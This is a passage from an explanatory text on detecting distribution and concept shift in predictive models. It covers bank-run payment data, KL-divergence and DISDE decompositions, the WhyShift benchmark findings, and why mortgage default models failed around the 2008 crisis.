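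Many of the individual withdrawals probably looked ordinary. This is an inference from a 2019 examination, which noted that the bank's investment-firm customers typically had large and irregular cash flows. A large transfer from such a firm could mean that it was funding a new company or moving its money out because it no longer trusted the bank.

Ordinary requests can add up to an extraordinary total. Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers, and each has a 2% chance of emptying an account on a given day, independently of the others. The bank expects 20 such withdrawals a day, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. If 250 customers empty their accounts on the same day, the count is about 52 standard deviations above the mean, even if every request is identical to one from the week before. The hidden context has changed, because customers now share a fear that the bank will fail, and that fear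 makes them act together.

Payment records from other banks support part of this picture. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) compared each bank's daily net outflow with its average over the previous year. It classed a bank as having a run if the outflow exceeded that average by more than five standard deviations, which had happened on fewer than 0.2% of bank-days in the preceding year. Twenty-two banks met this test between 9 and 14 March.

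On the main run days, these banks sent only about 20% more payments than usual, but the total value rose by roughly 300%, so the average payment was more than three times its normal size. A monitor that counted payments might have missed the runs, but one that tracked total value or payment size would have caught them. Because payments were larger, the individual inputs had also changed to some extent. Silicon Valley Bank had already dropped out of the data by those days, so the figures do not show how unusual its own customers' withdrawals were.

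The surge appeared in the payment system for large transfers but hardly at all in the one that households mostly use. Cipriani and colleagues conclude that relatively few, large depositors drove the runs.

*Real-Time Identification and High Frequency Analysis of Deposits Outflows* (Rainone, 2021) had already proposed monitoring totals, using control charts, a standard tool for spotting unusual values in a series, to detect sudden deposit outflows in payment data. For Silicon Valley Bank, though, an alarm on 9 March would have come one day before the bank failed.

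Earlier warning signs appeared in data other than withdrawals. At the end of 2022, 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured and so at risk if the bank failed. Unrealized losses on its securities had grown in a year from about $1.6 billion to $17.7 billion, more than its capital of $15.5 billion. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review, the bank had failed its internal liquidity stress tests and changed its assumptions to make the measured risks smaller. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, the parent company had failed supervisors' quarterly earnings screens since early 2022 and began failing the liquidity screen at the end of that year. On 8 March, another bank, Silvergate, announced that it would close, and customers began to discuss Silicon Valley Bank's solvency on social media.

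None of these signals would have given the date of a run. Cipriani and colleagues found many banks with weaker balance sheets that did not suffer one. Of the 30 banks whose shares lost more than 20%, only nine had a run. These signals can help an operator decide how seriously to take an alarm on withdrawals, but treating every weak balance sheet as a run would raise many false alarms.

### Effects that reach the inputs later

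A crisis that doesn't show in the inputs at first may show in them later. At Three Mile Island, the escaping water set off the sump alarm after 11 minutes, and the steam shook the pumps after an hour. In the bank runs, payments coming in to the affected banks were normal on Friday 10 March and about 20% below normal on Monday. The drop was mainly in payments from the largest banks. These banks had received much of the money withdrawn on Friday, and Cipriani and colleagues think it plausible that they had worked out which banks were in trouble.

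For the wholesaler, late deliveries may lead to complaints and repeat orders. With 1,000 orders a month, the late rates used earlier imply 65 late deliveries in a normal month and 430 in the crisis. If one in ten customers with a late delivery places a second order, repeat orders rise from about 6 a month to 43. The extra 37 would hardly stand out, because the total number of orders normally varies by about 32 from month to month. If one in ten complains instead, complaints also rise from about 6 to 43. Complaints are normally rare and vary by only about 2.5 a month, so this increase is more than 14 standard deviations.

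A complaint is a report of an outcome, and it usually comes after the delivery date, when the wholesaler could have learned the same thing from its delivery records. Complaints are more useful where nobody records outcomes, or where outcomes take months to establish. For each event, the operator should therefore estimate when the harm begins, when its effects reach the inputs and when checked outcomes arrive. The sump alarm came while the reactor core could still be saved, but by the time radiation alarms indicated ruptured fuel rods, some of the damage had occurred.

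Late effects can also disappear. Customers might send repeat orders for a few weeks, then give up and return to their old habits while deliveries are still late. A monitor that compared only the latest month with the month before the crisis would find no difference. Souza and colleagues describe a related case where the inputs look the same at the beginning and end of a period, but the classes have changed places in between. If the change is gradual, intermediate windows can let a monitor follow each class and detect the change without outcomes. This is a reason to keep a series of past windows rather than a single reference set. The series doesn't help when a sudden change leaves the inputs as they were, because there are no intermediate stages to follow.

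### More harm from the same mistakes

The operator can calculate in advance how much money it would lose by following an outdated rule. Suppose a supplier receives 100 emails, each from a customer asking to postpone a payment of 10,000 euros. If the supplier refuses a request, the customer pays now but takes its business elsewhere, and the supplier loses 600 euros in profit. If the supplier agrees, the customer may never pay.

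An unpaid invoice normally costs the supplier 10,000 euros. Suppose the bank cuts the supplier's credit line, but the supplier's customers remain as reliable as before. An unpaid invoice would then force the supplier to sell stock at a loss to pay its staff, raising the total cost to 20,000 euros.

| Chance that the customer never pays | Number of requests | Expected cost of agreeing, normal times | Expected cost of agreeing, crisis | Cost of refusing |
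|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | €100 | €200 | €600 |
| 4% | 30 | €400 | €800 | €600 |
| 8% | 10 | €800 | €1,600 | €600 |

In normal times, the supplier should agree whenever the chance of non-payment is below 600 / 10,000, or 6%. It grants 90 requests and refuses 10:

60 × €100 + 30 × €400 + 10 × €600 = €24,000

If it keeps the same rule in the crisis, the expected cost is

60 × €200 + 30 × €800 + 10 × €600 = €42,000

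The threshold should now be 600 / 20,000, or 3%, so the supplier should also refuse the 30 requests with a 4% risk:

60 × €200 + 30 × €600 + 10 × €600 = €36,000

Changing the rule saves 6,000 euros, a third of the increase. The crisis adds the other 12,000 euros even with the best rule. Under the old rule, the supplier would expect 1.8 unpaid invoices per 100 requests both before and during the crisis, so it has to look for the warning in its own accounts.

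A near miss before Three Mile Island shows how much the harm from an error can depend on circumstances. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had the same make of reactor. The level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. The President's Commission reports no serious consequences. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in an internal memo that at full power, fuel damage would have been possible and perhaps probable. The quick closure also helped, so low power alone doesn't explain the outcome, but the incident shows why a count of harmless errors can be falsely reassuring.

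### Events that nobody wrote down

The procedure covers only events that someone thought of. Before Three Mile Island, regulators and engineers had studied in great detail what would happen if a huge cooling pipe broke. The President's Commission found that they had neglected smaller leaks because they assumed a plant that could survive the worst break could handle anything less. A small leak turned out to be more confusing than a large break because it developed slowly and people had to interpret it.

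Some people had thought of this. The engineer's memo about Davis-Besse was 13 months old at the time of the accident, and an engineer at another power company had analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure more than a year before it. But no new instructions reached the operators. A completed table helps only if it reaches the people who would use it.

A list of possible crises can also include the right event with the wrong numbers. Every bank knows that runs happen, but according to the Federal Reserve OIG, Silicon Valley Bank's managers and supervisors seem to have presumed that loyalty would keep its customers from leaving. Past runs would have been a poor guide to the speed of this one. Silicon Valley Bank lost about 25% of its deposits in a day, while Cipriani and colleagues cite research on three Italian banks that lost an average of 3% over about four weeks between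 2012 and 2019.

An operator can prepare for more kinds of crisis by starting from the input and listing the conditions that must hold for the usual outcome to follow, rather than naming events that might disrupt it. A routine order arrives on time if the port is open, drivers are available and the goods are in stock. A strike, a storm or a war could close the port, and checking whether it is open would detect a closure from any of these causes or from one that nobody has imagined. The list of conditions can still be incomplete. At Three Mile Island, the missing condition was that the water in the reactor was not boiling, although the control room already had the pressure and temperature readings needed to check it.

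## Measuring how much of a shift the inputs reveal

Once the delayed goods have arrived, the wholesaler has order forms and delivery results from both before and during the port closure. It can use them to calculate how much of the change in its data was visible in the forms alone. The result comes too late to help in that crisis, but it shows what an input monitor could have detected.

### Splitting the change in the data

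The KL divergence compares how common each kind of case is in the new data and in the old:

KL = Σ new share × ln(new share / old share)

The sum runs over every kind of case, and ln is the natural logarithm. A kind of case that is as common as before adds zero to the sum. Individual terms can be negative, but the total is always zero or more.

A "kind of case" can be a kind of input or a combination of input and outcome. The probability of a combination is P(X) · P(Y|X), and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence splits exactly:

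KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X)

KL(Y|X) compares new and old outcomes for each kind of input, then averages the results over the new mix of inputs. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues built the DetectShift method on this identity in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (2023).

In the order book, bulk orders rose from 10% to 15% of the total. The late rate rose from 5% to 40% for routine orders and from 20% to 60% for bulk orders.

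Inputs: 0.85 ln(0.85/0.90) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.012

Outcomes of routine orders: 0.40 ln(0.40/0.05) + 0.60 ln(0.60/0.95) = 0.556

Outcomes of bulk orders: 0.60 ln(0.60/0.20) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.80) = 0.382

Outcomes given inputs: 0.85 × 0.556 + 0.15 × 0.382 = 0.530

The *inputs' share* of the shift is KL(X) divided by KL(X, Y), here 0.012 / 0.542, or about 2%. It would be 0% in a pure concept shift and 100% in a covariate shift.

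### Estimating the split with classifiers

With only two kinds of order, the wholesaler can simply count. Real forms have dozens of fields, and most combinations of values occur once or never. DetectShift therefore pools old and new cases, tags each one as old or new, and trains a classifier on part of the pool to predict the tag. If the pool is half old and half new, the classifier's odds estimate how much more common a case has become:

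new share / old share ≈ p / (1 − p)

Here p is the classifier's probability that the case is new, so the odds are p/(1 − p). If the pool has unequal numbers of old and new cases, the odds must first be multiplied by the number of old cases divided by the number of new ones. The average logarithm of the odds, over new cases held back from training, estimates the divergence. A classifier that receives only inputs gives KL(X), and one that also receives outcomes gives KL(X, Y). Subtracting the first from the second gives KL(Y|X).

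A perfect classifier that received only the order type could barely distinguish the two periods. It would give a bulk order a 60% chance of coming from the new period and a routine order a 49% chance. If it also received the outcome, it would give a late routine order an 88% chance.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on the classifiers. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, splits a related measure in the same way and proves which errors are possible. A weak inputs-only classifier can only make the change in meaning look too large, while a weak classifier of inputs and outcomes can only make it look too small, which would make an input monitor seem more effective than it is.

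Oda's measure has a maximum of ln 2, or 0.693, whereas the KL divergence is infinite if the new data contain something that never occurred in the old. For the order book, Oda's term for the inputs would be about 0.003 and the term for changed meaning about 0.096, so the inputs' share is about 3%, close to the KL result. Because the total is capped, an inputs' term of 0.6 leaves at most 0.093 for changed meaning, even if every outcome has reversed. A small value for changed meaning is then inconclusive, and Oda recommends deferring the decision.

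A model trained on one period can make extra errors on another period's data even when the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed, because the new inputs are unlike any it learned from. Training a model on each period, testing it on the other, and counting the extra errors is therefore an unreliable way to measure concept shift. On artificial data where the relation never changed, Oda found that a score of this type rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the two sets of inputs moved apart.

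### Checking the estimates against chance

To test whether the inputs have shifted, DetectShift shuffles the old and new tags among the test cases, perhaps 100 times, and recalculates the divergence after each shuffle. If the original value is larger than all 100 shuffled ones, the p-value is 1/101, or about 1%. When the inputs haven't shifted, the tags are arbitrary, so the original value is no more likely than any other to be the largest. A test at the 5% level therefore gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time, even with a poor classifier, though a poor classifier makes the test miss more real shifts.

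DetectShift tests for a change in P(Y|X) by keeping the new inputs as they are and replacing their outcomes with random draws from an outcome model fitted to the pooled training cases. It does not shuffle all the tags, because that would also erase any change in the mix of inputs. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed, the real outcomes should look like one more set of draws. The false-alarm rate is at most α plus the average total variation distance between the simulated and true outcomes of the whole test batch. Small errors per order add up over a batch, so the outcome model has to be good.

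In simulations with samples of 2,500 cases, the test for a change in what the inputs mean kept its false-alarm rate near the intended 5% when only the inputs changed, and its detection rate approached 100% as their meaning changed more. Maia Polo and colleagues also mixed images from one collection of handwritten digits into another. DetectShift detected a change in the images but no evident change in what they meant, which is plausible because a written 7 is a 7 in both collections. Giving more weight to old images that resembled the new ones then improved a classifier's predictions.

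### Splitting the extra mistakes

The KL split describes the data without reference to any model. A manager is more likely to want to know how many of the extra mistakes came from the new mix of orders. The simplest way to find out is to apply the old late rates to the new mix:

0.85 × 5% + 0.15 × 20% = 7.25%

The change in the mix of inputs alone raises the error rate from 6.5% to 7.25%. The change in what the inputs mean raises it the rest of the way to 43%, accounting for 35.75 of the 36.5 percentage points.

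*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes similar reasoning for credit-scoring models. It tests whether a different mix of borrowers or a covariate shift can explain a drop in performance, then attributes the rest to the model itself and interprets it as concept drift. A remainder like this also includes any errors from the earlier steps. The split also depends on the order of the steps. If the wholesaler applied the new late rates to the old mix first, the error rate would rise to 42%, leaving one point for the mix instead of 0.75. The difference is small here but grows when the mix and the late rates both change a lot.

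New kinds of input cause a more serious problem. Suppose the wholesaler starts selling surgical gloves during the crisis, and 70% of the glove orders arrive late. No one knows how often glove orders would have been late a year earlier, so no calculation can establish whether that rate has changed. The two periods can be compared only on inputs that occur in both.

DISDE, short for "distribution shift decomposition", is designed around this restriction. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, define a shared mix of inputs that gives most weight to those common in both periods:

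shared(x) ∝ old(x) · new(x) / (old(x) + new(x))

The weight is zero for any input that is missing from either period. In the order book, the shared mix is 88% routine and 12% bulk. DISDE moves from the old error rate to the new one in three steps:

| Source of extra mistakes | What changes | Error rate | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the difficult familiar inputs | Old mix to shared mix, with old late rates | 6.5% to 6.8% | 0.3 points |
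| Changed meaning | Old late rates to new ones, on the shared mix | 6.8% to 42.4% | 35.6 points |
| Inputs that were rare or absent before | Shared mix to new mix, with new late rates | 42.4% to 43% | 0.6 points |

When there are many input fields, the weights come from a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. A case from either period gets more weight the more its inputs resemble those from the other period. The operator needs checked outcomes from the new period, but only enough to evaluate a model, not to train one.

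The gloves would fall under "rare or absent before", and DISDE would count their late deliveries as an effect of the inputs. That would be misleading if gloves had always arrived on time before the port closed. In a crisis that brings many unfamiliar inputs, DISDE can understate how much harm came from concept shift.

### When the two splits disagree

For the order book, both methods attribute about 98% of the shift to changed meaning. But their results can differ widely, because the KL divergence counts every change in the data, while DISDE counts only changes in the model's errors.

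Suppose the order form also records whether an order came through the website. In the crisis, the share of orders placed there rises from 1% to 50%, but using the website is unrelated to the kind of order or to lateness. KL(X) then rises from 0.012 to 1.63, and the inputs' share from 2% to 75%. DISDE still attributes 35.6 of the 36.5 points to changed meaning. An input monitor would easily detect the move to the website, but its operator would learn nothing about late deliveries from it.

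KL(Y|X) and DISDE can also differ in sign. If late deliveries stopped, P(Y|X) would have changed and KL(Y|X) would be positive, but DISDE's estimate would be negative because the model would make fewer mistakes. Gains and losses can also cancel out in DISDE's average. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) addresses this by searching for subgroups with large losses. An expert has to choose in advance the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth reporting.

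The KL split reflects what an input monitor can detect more closely than DISDE does, but DISDE is closer to measuring the harm to the model's performance. Attributing a large share of the shift to the inputs is reassuring only if the inputs that changed are related to that harm.

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts whose causes they knew. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had a job, without using education as an input. Accuracy dropped from 70% to 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. DISDE attributed a substantial part of the loss to a change in how the inputs related to employment. When the researchers added education, the hidden context, to the inputs and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland reached 70%. In another experiment, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under,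 and DISDE correctly attributed most of the loss to the change in inputs. Reweighting the training data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

DISDE can also be applied to a neural network's internal representations instead of its raw inputs. Cai and colleagues did this with satellite images, comparing those from before 2013 with those from 2016 onwards. They examined DANN, a training method that makes the representations of old and new images hard to tell apart. DANN reduced the performance loss from changed representations, but the loss from a changed relation between representation and label grew, and accuracy on the new images was no better. A monitor of those representations would probably have detected less shift, even though the model made just as many mistakes.

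### A small share can still set off an alarm

The inputs' share in the order book is only 2%, but the change in the mix is not hard to detect. The wholesaler normally expects 40 bulk orders in 400, with a standard deviation of 6. An alarm that goes off above 52 bulk orders has a false-alarm rate of about 2.3%. In the crisis, the expected number rises to 60, and the alarm goes off about 87% of the time. Both rates use the normal approximation.

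It takes about this many orders because each form adds little evidence. In the crisis, an order form adds an average of 0.012, the KL divergence, to the log-likelihood ratio, a running score of the evidence for the crisis mix over the normal one. Four hundred forms add about 4.9, while ten orders with checked outcomes would add 5.4. The inputs' share compares evidence per case, so a monitor can make up for weak evidence from each form by using many forms. At 1,000 orders a month, collecting 400 forms takes about 12 days.

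A high share does not guarantee quick detection. If bulk orders rose from 10% to 11% and the late rates did not change, the inputs' share would be 100%, but the wholesaler would need about 9,000 orders to detect the change with the same reliability.

The forms are evidence only about the mix, no matter how many arrive. The alarm would go off just as often if the late rates had not changed and the error rate were 7.25% instead of 43%.

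### What benchmarks of tabular data find

In 2023, Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, introduced WhyShift, a benchmark built from US census and traffic data. They applied DISDE to 169 pairs of datasets between which a model lost more than 8 points of accuracy. In 87.2% of the pairs, changed meaning accounted for over half of the loss. (Elsewhere the paper puts the proportion due primarily to changed meaning at 80%.) Six of their comparisons show the range:

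| Prediction task | Training data → new data | Accuracy lost | Part due to changed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Recent house moves | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
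| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that hidden context, such as local economic conditions, is the reason. They expect fewer such shifts in image data, because a photograph usually contains nearly everything needed to label it.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a 2025 revision of the WhyShift paper (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), covers eight datasets and 172 pairs, and still finds that changes in P(Y|X) are the most common. Zeng and colleagues also used DISDE, in 7,650 comparisons between US states. On the insurance task, they adjusted models with 32 checked outcomes from the new state. This improved performance by 1.2 points on average, but by 5.4 points in the 500 comparisons where DISDE attributed the largest losses to changes in P(Y|X). New outcomes should help most where old ones mislead, so the pattern suggests that DISDE was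 detecting real changes in P(Y|X).

In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested TabPFN v2, a newer pretrained model for tabular data, on WhyShift data. It performed fairly well under covariate shift but deteriorated substantially under concept shift, which suggests that better models do not remove the problem.

The mix of shifts differs in benchmarks from other fields. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), five of the seven most severe shifts involve inputs outside the range of the training data, and only two are changes in P(Y|X) with overlapping inputs. This does not contradict WhyShift, because the benchmark's designers chose how to divide each dataset, and a count of shifts in a benchmark partly reflects such choices.

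### Why differences between places say little about crises

WhyShift's headline figure describes pairs with a large loss of accuracy, not a random sample of changes. The 169 pairs come from only seven settings, and many share the same source, so they provide much less evidence than 169 independent pairs would.

Nearly all of these measurements compare places. The differences in wages, industries and living costs between California and Puerto Rico built up over decades, but a crisis changes a single place within days or weeks. People may respond by changing what they order or apply for, which would alter the inputs as well. Comparing two places doesn't measure how strong that response would be.

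Comparisons over time are more relevant here, but WhyShift has only one, and it is the exception in the table. Changed meaning accounted for just 13% of the loss between 2010 and 2017. Those years are far apart and neither is the start of a crisis, so this result is no better a guide to a sudden shock than the comparisons between places. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark on the exchange of gases and energy between ecosystems and the air, found that old and new inputs were harder to tell apart across time than across locations, so one cannot assume that inputs generally change more over time than between places.

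The split also depends on which inputs the model receives, so even a good estimate from one company may not apply to another whose forms have different fields.

The benchmark results are good evidence that changes in P(Y|X) cause much of the performance loss on tabular data about people, but they do not show how often such changes leave the inputs looking normal. Between California and Puerto Rico, for example, changes in P(Y|X) caused 89% of the loss, yet an input monitor could probably tell the two populations apart from a modest number of census records.

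Better evidence comes from one institution's records before and during a crisis. A few such records exist, including a set of Brazilian credit data. Maia Polo and colleagues applied DetectShift to this data and found that the part of the shift outside the inputs grew as the pandemic began.

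## Loan applications in the mortgage crisis and the pandemic

Mortgage lenders keep both the application and the payment record, so researchers can compare data with the same fields from one country before and during a crisis. The census benchmarks could not be used for this comparison. The input is the loan application, and the outcome is whether the borrower defaults within a set period, usually two years.

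The two fields that matter most are the *credit score* and the *loan-to-value ratio*. The credit score summarizes how reliably a person has repaid past debts, and a higher score is better. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. A borrower with a ratio of 95% will owe more than the home is worth if its price falls by more than 5%.

### Safer on paper

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied US subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with blemished credit histories. They fitted a default model to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000. It was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The inputs included the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and whether the borrower had documented income and assets. They then left the model unchanged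 and compared its predictions with the fate of later loans:

| Year of loan | Average credit score | Predicted to default | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 611 | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 2002 | 624 | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| 2003 | 637 | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| 2004 | 639 | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| 2005 | 639 | 6.4% | 21.1% |
| 2006 | 636 | 7.7% | 33.2% |

(The predicted rates are the actual rates minus the average errors in the paper.)

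From 2001 to 2006, the predicted default rate fell by about a third while the actual rate doubled. An operator who watched only the model's predictions would have concluded that the loans were getting safer. The model missed about three-quarters of the defaults on 2006 loans. The true gap between predicted and actual defaults was probably wider, because the records end in May 2008, when many of those loans were less than two years old.

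The method worked while conditions were stable. Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to the earliest low-documentation loans and tested it on similar loans from 1999 and 2000. The average error was below one percentage point.

### What lenders stopped checking

Their explanation is securitization, which means turning loans into securities and selling them to investors. Lenders securitized about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

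A loan officer can find out things that are missing from the reported data, such as whether the applicant is about to lose a job or whether an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Investors cannot verify these findings, so they pay the same price for any two loans with the same reported data. Turning away applicants who would default therefore benefits a lender much less if it sells its loans than if it keeps them, and a lender that sells eventually has no reason to spend time on these checks.

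In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants with identical forms, 80 have a 5% chance of default and 20 have a 40% chance. A careful officer rejects 15 of the risky 20, leaving 85 borrowers and 6 expected defaults, a rate of about 7%. If the lender stops checking and accepts everyone, expected defaults rise to 12, a rate of 12%, even though the accepted forms look the same as before.

Interest rates support this account. In 1997, the credit score and loan-to-value ratio explained only 3% of the variation in subprime interest rates, so lenders must have set rates largely by other factors. By 2006, they explained 50%. Rates also became more similar among borrowers with the same score, especially at low scores, where unreported facts should matter most. This counts against the rival explanation that cheaper funding simply led lenders to accept riskier borrowers. If lenders had still been telling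 those borrowers apart, the spread of rates should have widened.

The interest rate was an input to the default model, so its closer link to credit scores was a change in P(X). A monitor that tracked how the fields relate to one another could have detected it years before the worst defaults, but the operator would still have had to guess what the change meant. Rajan and colleagues point out that rates would also have followed scores more closely if the scores had become more accurate, which would have been an improvement.

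If the missing information caused the errors, they should be larger for loans with less documentation. Models refitted each year to all earlier loans underestimated the 2006 default rate by 20.1 percentage points for loans with little documentation and by 9.8 points for fully documented loans. The two errors were about equal for 2001 and 2002, so the explanation fits the later years better.

Falling house prices also contributed to the errors. Rajan and colleagues gave the refitted model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no lender could have known. The average error fell from 15.1 to 6.1 percentage points for 2006 loans and from 8.3 to 4.9 for 2005 loans. Adding house prices made little difference for loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising. They did not also add actual changes in unemployment, so some of the remaining error may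 reflect other economic changes rather than careless lending.

Professionals who used such models were slow to react. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%, but only in November 2007.

### One year's loans as a guide to another's

An and colleagues (2012) found a similar gap over just three years. Their model, fitted to fixed-rate subprime loans from 2003, predicted roughly 40% too few defaults among loans from 2006. This summary comes from Kiefer and Mayock's *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (2020). They objected that both earlier studies covered only loans in private securities, a market that had since almost disappeared.

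Kiefer and Mayock used nearly 24 million loans from 2004 to 2016, from safe borrowers as well as risky ones. A loan counted as a default if, within 24 months, the borrower fell at least 90 days behind or went bankrupt, or the lender wrote off the debt or began foreclosure. They fitted a separate model to each year's loans and used it to predict defaults in every year. Here are the averages for home-purchase loans in four of those years:

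| | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 708 | 705 | 705 | 737 |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 79% | 81% | 83% | 85% |
| Debt payments as share of income | 32% | 33% | 36% | 34% |
| House prices over the next two years | +7% | −5% | −12% | +11% |
| Loans that defaulted | 5.1% | 8.6% | 11.8% | 1.4% |

The applications from 2006 and 2007 look much alike, but the default rate rose by more than a third. A logistic regression fitted to the 2006 loans predicted 37% too few defaults for 2007, which works out at a rate of about 7.4%. Since a model of this kind reproduces the overall rate in its own training data, 8.6%, the extra defaults can be split as in the order book:

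Changed mix of applications, old default rates: 8.6% to 7.4%

Changed default rates for similar applications: 7.4% to 11.8%

On this estimate, the new mix of loans should have slightly reduced defaults, so the change in how loan characteristics related to default accounts for more than the whole increase. The split between these two effects is only as accurate as the model's description of the 2006 loans. For refinancing loans, the shortfall was larger, at 52%.

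A model fitted to 2007 purchase loans predicted 363% too many defaults for 2015, and a model fitted to 2015 loans predicted 84% too few for 2007. Predictions were more accurate when the economy was steadier. A model fitted to 2012 loans was off by at most 20% for each year from 2013 to 2016.

Kiefer and Mayock also trained random forests to test whether the simple formula was the problem. Random forests combine the votes of many decision trees and can represent much more complicated relations. They gave the forests and a second set of regressions the actual changes in house prices, mortgage rates and unemployment over the two years after each loan. The forests usually did worse than the regressions. A forest trained on 2007 loans predicted 543 defaults among the 2015 purchase loans, but there were 9,619.

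This is weak evidence against flexible models in general. The forest counted a loan as a default only if at least 70% of its trees voted that way, a cutoff the researchers had chosen using 2004 loans. The regressions instead added up probabilities. A fixed cutoff can give a badly wrong total even when the forest ranks borrowers sensibly. Still, greater flexibility didn't solve the problem in this test.

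### Why the loan-to-value ratio changed its meaning

Economists have two main theories of why people default on a mortgage. In one, they default when they owe more than the home is worth. In the other, they must also lose income or face some other shortage of cash. A lender can't see either event in an application, because both happen later. The loan-to-value ratio helps predict the first, but how well it does so depends on house prices.

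If a loan starts at 95% of a home's value, then, ignoring repayments, a 10% rise in prices lowers the loan-to-value ratio to 86%, and the owner can sell the home to pay off the debt. A 12% fall in prices raises the ratio to 108%, and the owner would still be in debt after a sale. A model trained in a boom would learn that a high starting ratio does little harm, even if people in the same trouble always behaved the same way.

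Mortgage records do not show what happens to a household's finances, so Kiefer and Mayock used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed US families since 1968. Among households with a mortgage, the average loan-to-value ratio was 56% in both 2005 and 2007. Two years later, 2.4% of the 2005 group owed more than their homes were worth, compared with 8.9% of the 2007 group.

Equal averages can hide differences between households, but the relation between the ratio and the chance of owing more than the home was worth two years later also changed. A ratio ten points higher raised that chance by 1.5 percentage points for the 2005 group, 3.8 for the 2007 group and 5.3 for the 2009 group. Recent borrowers were hit hardest. About a quarter of those who took out a mortgage in 2007 owed more than the home's value by 2009, though this figure rests on only 108 households.

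Unlike some other fields, mortgage payments as a share of income predicted the same share two years later about equally well throughout. An operator could use this kind of comparison to find which inputs' predictive value depends on the state of the economy.

The survey part of the study measures debt and home values rather than defaults, so it supports only part of the explanation. The mortgage records are also consistent with that explanation. Among 2007 purchase loans, borrowers with almost no down payment were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than otherwise similar borrowers with a loan-to-value ratio of 60% or less. Among 2016 loans, the difference was 0.9 points.

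Kiefer and Mayock add a second mechanism, based more on theory and other researchers' work. People decide how much to borrow partly by how they expect house prices to change, so the ratio also reflects their expectations. From 2007, those expectations were much less accurate. This is a version of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relations found in past data can break down when new conditions change how people behave. Rajan and colleagues make the same argument about lenders.

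### Training on good years and bad

A natural remedy is to train on a whole credit cycle. Kiefer and Mayock left out one year at a time, trained on all the others and predicted defaults in the missing year. This was generous to the models, since a lender in 2007 could not have had loans from 2015. The results for purchase loans, as the percentage by which each model predicted too many defaults (+) or too few (−), were:

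| Year left out | Regression, application data only | Regression with later economic changes | Forest with later economic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | +47% | −7% | +119% |
| 2007 | −55% | −4% | +216% |
| 2009 | +17% | +32% | +189% |
| 2012 | +68% | −1% | +4% |
| 2015 | +111% | +32% | −27% |

When the model used only application data, training it on the full cycle mainly prevented the most extreme errors. For 2015, the worst model trained on a single year predicted 363% too many defaults, while the full-cycle model predicted 111% too many. For 2007, the full-cycle model missed more than half the defaults, hardly better than the average single-year model, which missed 61%. As with the wholesaler's port, the model could only predict an average over past contexts.

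The regression that also received the later economic changes came within 4% for 2007. But nobody knows those changes when a loan application arrives, and a forecast of them made in 2006 might well have been wrong. The extra data also made some results worse. For refinancing loans from 2008, it increased the shortfall from 53% to 70%, and for 2015 it increased the excess from 264% to 563%.

### Careless lending or a changing economy

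Kiefer and Mayock call the securitization explanation unsatisfying because their models also failed after private securitization had nearly ended. The share of new first mortgages that went into private securities fell from about 42% in 2006 to 2% in the first nine months of 2019. Yet a model of 2009 purchase loans overpredicted defaults for 2015 by 42%, even after accounting for later economic changes.

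That result shows that default models can fail without securitization, but it doesn't show that securitization was harmless before 2008. The model in this example was too pessimistic about a recovering economy, whereas the subprime model was too optimistic, even about loans from 2001 to 2004, when house prices were rising. The economy alone also can't easily explain the difference between documented and undocumented loans, unless borrowers with undocumented loans were more exposed to it. Securitization and house prices probably both contributed to the subprime model's failure, with house prices mattering most for loans from 2005 to 2007.

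The two explanations differ in whether a monitor could have detected the change at the time of application. If lenders had stopped checking, the change was already present then, and a lender could have found it by thoroughly investigating a random sample of applicants. If house prices were to blame, even a perfect investigation in 2006 would have missed it, because the crisis came between the application and the outcome.

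### How much the applications changed

In both cases the inputs changed too, so neither was a pure concept shift. From 2000 to 2006, the share of subprime loans with little documentation rose from 23.5% to 44.0%, the average loan-to-value ratio rose from 82% to 87%, and the number of loans in the data grew fivefold. In the wider market, fixed-rate loans rose from 66% of purchase loans in 2005 to 90% in 2007. With hundreds of thousands of loans a year, any significance test would have detected these changes.

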